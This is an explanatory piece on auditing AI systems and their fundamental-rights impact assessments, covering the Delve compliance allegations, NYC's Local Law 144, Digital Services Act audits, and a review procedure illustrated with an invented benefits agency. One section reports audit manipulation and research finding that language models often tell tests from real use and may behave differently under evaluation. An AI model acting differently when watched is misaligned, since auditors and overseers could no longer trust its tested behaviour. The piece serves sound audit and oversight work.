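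Delve is a US start-up that was valued at $300 million. In March 2026, a pseudonymous Substack post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accused it of faking its customers' compliance. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in the MIT student newspaper The Tech, describes the writer as a former client. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists the main allegations, which are that Delve generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls, and passed certification to unaccredited firms overseas. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the liability. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still called the claims allegations.

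Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it does not issue compliance reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It attributes the similarity between reports to standard sets of controls, and says its ready-made policies and board minutes are templates that customers have to review and finish.

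In a second, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, concedes that the company grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced free repeat audits, the removal of some audit firms, and a halt to any automation that interacts with audit workflows. He also described the posts as the product of a cyberattack, with fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. According to The Tech, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Delve's other founder described as "parting ways". None of this is a finding of fraud. Removing audit firms and offering repeat audits is consistent with either weak controls or serious misconduct.

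Delve says that customers receive a draft report to edit before the licensed auditors independently test the controls. An auditor who starts from a finished-looking draft may look for reasons to confirm it. That risk matters to users of any such tool, whoever is right about Delve.

A similar argument about identical reports applies to FRIAs. Two agencies can reasonably use the same words to explain what Article 27 requires, but if they also list the same harms in the same order with the same ratings, a reviewer should ask what each agency found out for itself.

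### The Commission's planned tool

The European Commission also plans to offer a tool of its own, the online version of the FRIA template.

A public tool is worth building because many small deployers would otherwise buy a commercial one, with whatever labels and rules its vendor chose. A common format would also let authorities compare answers. For example, if 30 agencies use the same scoring software and only two mention children, the authority can ask the other 28 about children.

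A form that is easy to complete may also be easy to complete badly. A deployer may take a message that all fields are filled in as official confirmation that the assessment is adequate. If the tool suggests wording, the same phrases will appear in thousands of files. These criticisms apply more to a tool that scores or drafts answers than to a plain form, and the Commission has announced an aid for filling in the form. Much will depend on small design choices, such as whether a deployer can enter "not known" and still submit the form.

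The trial of the draft template could help settle this. If the AI Office has to choose among volunteers, it plans to balance them by area of use, size, type of deployer and member state. Volunteers are probably more careful than most organisations, so their forms may look better than later ones. To test for false assurance, the AI Office could give several participants the same fictional case with a known gap, such as missing data on disability, and count how many completed forms show the gap. Asking participants whether the template was easy to use would not reveal false assurance.

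### Design rules

Most of these failures have a remedy in the design of the tool. The most useful change is to replace the single status with separate labels for what the evidence supports, what it contradicts, what nobody knows, and what somebody has decided. For the benefits agency in March 2029, part of the screen might look like this:

| Statement in the FRIA | Label | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
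| An officer reviews each flag before the agency stops a payment | Contradicted | 720 traces, with a link to each |
| Officers can recognise wrong flags | Supported, in an announced test | They rejected 36 of 40 planted errors in January 2028 |
| Self-employed tenants are not put off from claiming | Not known | Nobody has asked them; the claims manager will do so by June |
| Continuing to pay during a check is worth the cost | Judgement | The head of housing benefit signed it, with reasons; the finance director objected |

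The tool should not combine these rows into a percentage, because one contradicted statement about stopped payments may matter more than twenty supported ones about training records.

Each factual statement needs a link to the records that support it and, if it includes a count, to the query that produced the count. When the agency deletes those records, the statement's label should change to "no longer checkable" and give the date. The tool should also show which version of the law its rules follow. Microsoft's template, for example, still gives the pre-July-amendment date for the high-risk rules.

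For judgements, the tool should leave the box empty until a named person writes the reason. If a language model drafts any other part, the draft should stay marked as unchecked until somebody has compared it with the evidence. Neither rule guarantees that people will think about what they submit, since a manager in a hurry can paste in last year's reason. But the tool can at least show the reader that the reason is identical to last year's.

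Vendors may resist these rules because a screen full of unknowns is harder to sell than one that is all green. The agency can counter this when buying by giving each vendor the same test file, with a broken complaints feed, a missing group field and a provider's test from another city, and choosing a product that shows all three problems.

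## Auditing the assessment and its evidence

The benefits agency writes its own FRIA, chooses the evidence for it and runs the system being assessed. The AI Act does not require anyone to audit the result. An audit can make the FRIA more credible if the auditor has less at stake than the agency, chooses which statements to test, and gets at least some of the evidence from sources other than the agency. An auditor who reads only the file the agency prepared adds little credibility.

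### What an auditor can check

Suppose the FRIA states that the agency restores wrongly withheld payments within two days of a complaint. An auditor could check any of the following:

| Check | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A process exists | Does the agency have a procedure for restoring payments? | The written procedure and the name of the officer in charge |
| The claim is true | Does the money arrive within two days? | Bank dates for complaints that the auditor picked |
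| People are not harmed | Did the households come through without lasting damage? | Accounts from the households, rent records, eviction notices |

The agency may have a good procedure that nobody follows. It may also pay within two days of every complaint, but too late for families who needed a month to find out how to complain. Auditors often favor the process check because it takes little work and the documents are easy to find.

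Auditors of digital systems mostly use techniques from financial auditing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists these techniques. At the agency, an auditor could read the complaints procedure (inspection), watch an officer review a flag (observation), question the head of housing benefit (inquiry), ask landlords whether the rent arrived (confirmation), or recalculate the override rate from the log (re-performance). The agency can strongly influence what an auditor learns by reading, watching and asking. For example, an officer who knows an auditor is watching will probably open the file. The agency has less influence over what landlords report or a calculation from raw entries.

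The auditor must also state how sure they are. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains the two standard levels. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states that the information is materially correct, meaning free of errors large enough to matter to a reader. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they found no evidence of a material error. Matching 200 complaints to bank payments might justify reasonable assurance about the two-day claim. Reading the procedure and interviewing two officers might justify limited assurance. Readers can overrate limited assurance, because an auditor who checked little can truthfully report finding nothing wrong.

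### Ritual, access and independence

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described audits as "rituals of verification". He argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's own control systems instead of its work. Organisations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit, and the audit reassures outsiders whether or not the work has improved. If managers at the benefits agency signed a monthly statement that they had looked at the oversight dashboard, the agency would pass such an audit even if no officer had read a payslip.

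No auditor can redo 7,200 reviews, so it can still be sensible to test the review procedure instead, provided it reliably produces good reviews. Someone first has to establish that reliability, for example by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) argues for audits by a company's own staff. Internal auditors can see almost everything and can object before launch, when changes are still easy to make. But their employer can ignore the report or keep it secret.

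Outside auditors are freer to publish but often have less access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that submitting inputs and looking at the outputs is not enough. An auditor with only that access to the benefits score could enter invented claims to see whether a different postcode changes the result, but could not find out that the training labels came from officers' suspicions, as they did in Amsterdam. Fuller access can expose trade secrets and claimants' data, which is why officials in Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests themselves.

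Independent auditors are not necessarily competent. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in or close to the auditing field and interviewed ten for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They recommend mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, disclosure of the key findings, and involvement of the people most likely to be harmed. They also recommend evaluating the auditors, and perhaps accrediting them.

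Even a good audit may change nothing. Birhane and colleagues found in *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024) that only some audit studies lead to the accountability their authors hope for. The benefits agency should therefore decide in advance what it will do with the report. For instance, it could promise to publish the report and to correct any statement in the assessment that the audit contradicts within 30 days.

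### Systems that behave differently under audit

Auditors can also be misled if the system treats them differently from everyone else. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the laboratory emissions test and ran cleanly only during it. Researchers discovered this by measuring the exhaust on the road. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), by Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, examines a software version of this trick called audit manipulation, in which a platform changes its answers to the regulator but not to anyone else. An auditor who relies only on public data is easy to fool, because the platform has the same data and can work out which answers will pass.

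A language model may behave differently under test even if nobody intended it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. If the benefits software uses a language model to read payslips, the model may handle obviously fictional payslips differently from real ones.

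The agency's auditor can partly guard against this by picking 100 past claims at random and running them through the test copy of the system, with the same version and the original inputs. If the copy gives claim 48213 a score other than 0.81, it is probably not the system that scored her claim, and its test results may not apply to real claimants. The auditor has to run this check before the agency deletes the stored inputs.

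A system may also change after the audit. Solarova and colleagues point out that platforms keep retraining and adjusting their algorithms, so a correct result can soon be out of date.

### New York's Local Law 144

Employers can satisfy New York City's Local Law 144 largely with numbers from their records. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must test the software for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

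The test compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two:

```
impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group
```

Suppose a tool decides who gets an interview:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.80 |

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all candidates. This can hide a large disparity. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and these are 40 men and 10 women, it has selected 8 percent of the men and 2 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

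The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.25 has met this duty, though it may be breaking discrimination law. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The calculation leaves out age and disability, and does not test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The auditor may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose it. The city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

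For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing documents do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer whose recruiters give a score no more weight than other criteria, and never let it overrule them, can conclude that its tool falls outside the definition and publish nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that uses no such tool or one that is ignoring the law.

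### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested the city's hotline by posing as people with complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

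The auditors also repeated the department's review of audits published by 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Since all 32 had published something, neither review could show how many employers should have published an audit but had not.

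The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than follow up on complaints. Most test calls had been misrouted, so the shortage of complaints was weak evidence of compliance. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations proactively, or to fully investigate those the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

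The city also relies on its agencies to self-report which AI tools they use, and a later Comptroller's report criticised it for this, according to City & State (2026).

### The case for a narrow duty

Supporters of a narrow duty can cite this same audit. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems because the rules specify what a published audit must contain. A duty to "ensure fairness" would have given them much less to check. A ratio is easy to calculate, which matters to small employers, and using the same formula lets outsiders compare companies. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the law's tests as a minimum set. They turned the tests into software, though they also list problems with the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself. A city could start with such a minimum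 and add age and disability once employers comply.

Most of the problems in New York arose because employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them and hardly anyone checked. The formula had little to do with them. The city could fix much of the first problem, without broadening the test, by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to publish either an audit or its reason for not needing one.

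But a narrow duty works only as a minimum, because an impact ratio leaves out how severe the harm is.

### What the Digital Services Act audits found

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of almost all their duties under the law. These include open-ended duties, such as managing risks to fundamental rights. The auditor has to reach reasonable assurance, but the rules provide few benchmarks.

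Zornetta examined the first 19 reports, published in late 2024, and found that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents. Deloitte recalculated the retailer Zalando's figures by applying Zalando's own methods to its internal data, and got different numbers from those Zalando had published. At LinkedIn, Deloitte could not verify the transparency figures because the company had no documented inventory of the systems that produced them. Few auditors systematically compared the platforms' reports with the EU's public database of content moderation decisions, which would have given them a second source.

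Many auditors also let the company define the standard. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) uses the accounting firm EY's audit of Facebook as its main example. EY had agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. Its criteria were the wording of the law and, where available, Meta's own definitions, such as 72 hours for "timely". Solarova and colleagues give an example that affects children. Platforms may not show profiling-based advertising to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, and in the Meta audits, users' stated age determined who counted as a minor. An audit of this kind can establish that Meta follows its own reading of the law, but that reading does not protect a child who enters a false birth date.

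The order of the documents may encourage this deference. The audit report on the Google Play app store that Google (2025) published opens with management's conclusions on each provision, followed by the accountants' report. Chapman (2025) argues in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that, without common standards, the value of an audit depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines key terms.

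The opinions were inconsistent too. The audit rules require reasonable assurance for negative opinions as well as positive ones, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), so missing evidence should lead to neither. But Solarova and colleagues compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its tests. YouTube's auditor reached a positive conclusion after stating that it had validated how the platform tells minors from adults, but it gave no accuracy figures. If admitting limits leads to a worse result for the client, auditors have a reason to disclose less.

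Samples were often small. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) quotes EY's example of checking 25 items from a population of more than 250. The benefits agency stopped 720 payments before a review in its first year, which was 10 percent of its 7,200 flags but only 1.5 percent of its 48,000 scores. A random sample of 25 flags would miss all of these payments about 7 percent of the time, and a random sample of 25 scores would miss them about 69 percent of the time. EY's approach of testing at least 15 more items would not help in those cases, because it applies only after the auditor finds an exception.

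Solarova and colleagues recommend testing platforms with simulated users. They cite a study of accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos it showed these accounts by saying they had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who read only TikTok's explanations would have had no reason to doubt them.

### Choosing and replacing the auditor

Under the DSA's independence rules, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous year, may not take a fee that depends on the result, and must stop auditing the platform after ten years. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

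In 2024, FTI Consulting, the auditor of the social network X, concluded that X had not met some of its duties to assess and reduce risks. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X declined to carry out the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the European Commission was investigating X. An industry group had recommended this approach. Its members include BDO as well as EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did 17 of the first 19 audits. The justification is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for these gaps, which leave the public without an independent view of the duties where it most needs one.

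A company can have legitimate reasons to change auditors, and FTI's work was open to criticism. FTI found that X had complied with its duty to give researchers access to data, while the Commission preliminarily found that it had not. Even so, other auditors may conclude that auditors who criticize their clients lose them.

In the second round of audits, published in late 2025, positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 percent and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent, according to KPMG figures in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The change could mean that platforms improved or that auditors became more lenient. The percentages for the two rounds also cover different sets of platforms.

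The benefits agency can reduce this problem by letting someone else, such as the national audit office or the elected council, choose the auditor. It can also appoint the auditor for a fixed three-year term and agree in advance to publish the report. The auditor can then write a negative report in the first year without losing the work before the contract ends.

### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer with two weeks and a small budget can still do better than many of these audits. The reviewer may be an auditor, an official at the market surveillance authority or a colleague from another department.

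1. Choose the claims that matter most. These are the ones that would hurt people badly if false, or that would change the decision to use the system. Leave the dates of training courses until last.
2. Trace each claim to raw records, from the sentence to the figure, from the figure to the query that produced it, and from the query to the log entries. If the trail ends at a dashboard, ask for the data behind it.
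3. Recompute at least one figure for each claim. Write the query before looking at the agency's version, so as not to copy its mistakes.
4. Draw cases independently. Take the list from a system that the author of the claim does not run, such as the payment system, pick cases with random numbers, and ask for the files the same day so that nobody has time to tidy them.
5. Look for people outside the log. A legal advice centre, a tenants' association or a pile of returned letters may lead to them.
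6. Interview the officers who review flags and the people who complained, without their managers or caseworkers in the room. Ask about the last case, not about what usually happens.
7. Write down a result for each claim, and write "not established" where the evidence stops.

A claim that is "not established" may be true, but the agency cannot yet justify stating it as a finding. Reviewers may feel pressure to choose between pass and fail, especially when the agency has cooperated and everyone is short of time. A reviewer who gives in will either approve a claim without evidence or make an accusation against the agency that the reviewer cannot prove.

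### Three claims from the benefits agency

The following results are invented, and all concern the agency's first year.

The assessment states, "Officers review 98 percent of flags within two working days." The reviewer traces this figure to a dashboard query that counts only flags with a `review_closed` entry. Officers closed 6,615 of these 6,750 flags in time, which is 98 percent. But the system produced 7,200 flags, and the other 450 have no closing entry. The correct figure is therefore 6,615 out of 7,200, or 92 percent.

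The reviewer then checks a random 30 of the 450 households in the payment system and finds that the agency is still withholding money from 12 of them. This suggests that it is withholding money from about 180 of the 450, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 100 to 270. The dashboard had left out the people who had waited longest. The result is "contradicted: 92 percent, and the agency is withholding money in some of the unreviewed cases".

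An agency says it answers every complaint within ten working days. A reviewer recomputes the figure from the complaints log and confirms that the agency answered all 140 logged complaints in time. The reviewer then asks a tenants' association and a legal advice centre for people who can show that they complained, and finds 20. Only 12 are in the log. Call handlers had recorded five of the others as "enquiries", and three had written directly to the officer who handled their claim. None of these eight had received an answer in time.

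The result is "true for registered complaints, contradicted for complaints in general". The reviewer should not add that 40 percent of complaints go missing, because people who turn to an advice centre may be the ones whose complaints went unanswered.

**"No household has lost its home because we withheld a payment."** The log cannot prove this claim, so the reviewer tries to contact the ten households that waited more than 60 days. Six reply, and five of them still live in the same homes. The sixth left after the landlord gave notice, but also had older rent debts. Of the other four, two do not answer, and the letters to the other two come back marked "moved away".

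The agency has no evidence for the word "no", and one case may refute it. But the reviewer cannot tell whether that tenant would have lost the flat anyway, so the result is "not established". The agency should remove the sentence and state what it knows about the ten households, including that it could not find two of them.

### What authorities can demand

A reviewer hired by the agency depends on the agency's cooperation, but the market surveillance authority can legally demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice and open investigations on its own initiative. These general powers over products and the companies that sell them come from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Article 74 of the AI Act extends them to AI systems and to everyone the Act covers, including deployers, as Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows.

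The Act adds some powers over providers:

| What the authority wants | From the provider | From the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Full access, where relevant and necessary for the authority's tasks | General power to demand documents |
| Training, validation and testing data | Full access on the same conditions | Usually has none |
| Source code | Only on a reasoned request, if the code is necessary to assess conformity and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient | Usually has none |
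| Logs | On a reasoned request under Article 21, for logs under the provider's control | General power to demand data, and the deployer's duty to cooperate under Article 26 |

Article 74 gives national authorities no express power to order a company to keep data. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office that power for the systems it supervises itself, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority that wants the agency's review log therefore has to rely on general powers and act before the agency deletes the entries. If it receives a complaint about the agency, it should immediately ask the agency to suspend deletion.

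The responsible authority depends on how the system is used. For a bank's credit scoring, it is normally the financial supervisor. For law enforcement, migration and the courts, it is the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. If an authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model inside the product, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

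Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have their own right to information under Article 77. The 2026 amendment routes their requests through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary and without undue delay. An equality body that suspects the benefits system flags members of group B too often can obtain the FRIA and any comparison of groups that the agency has made. But Article 77 covers only information created or maintained under the Act, so if the agency never compared the groups, there may be nothing to hand over.
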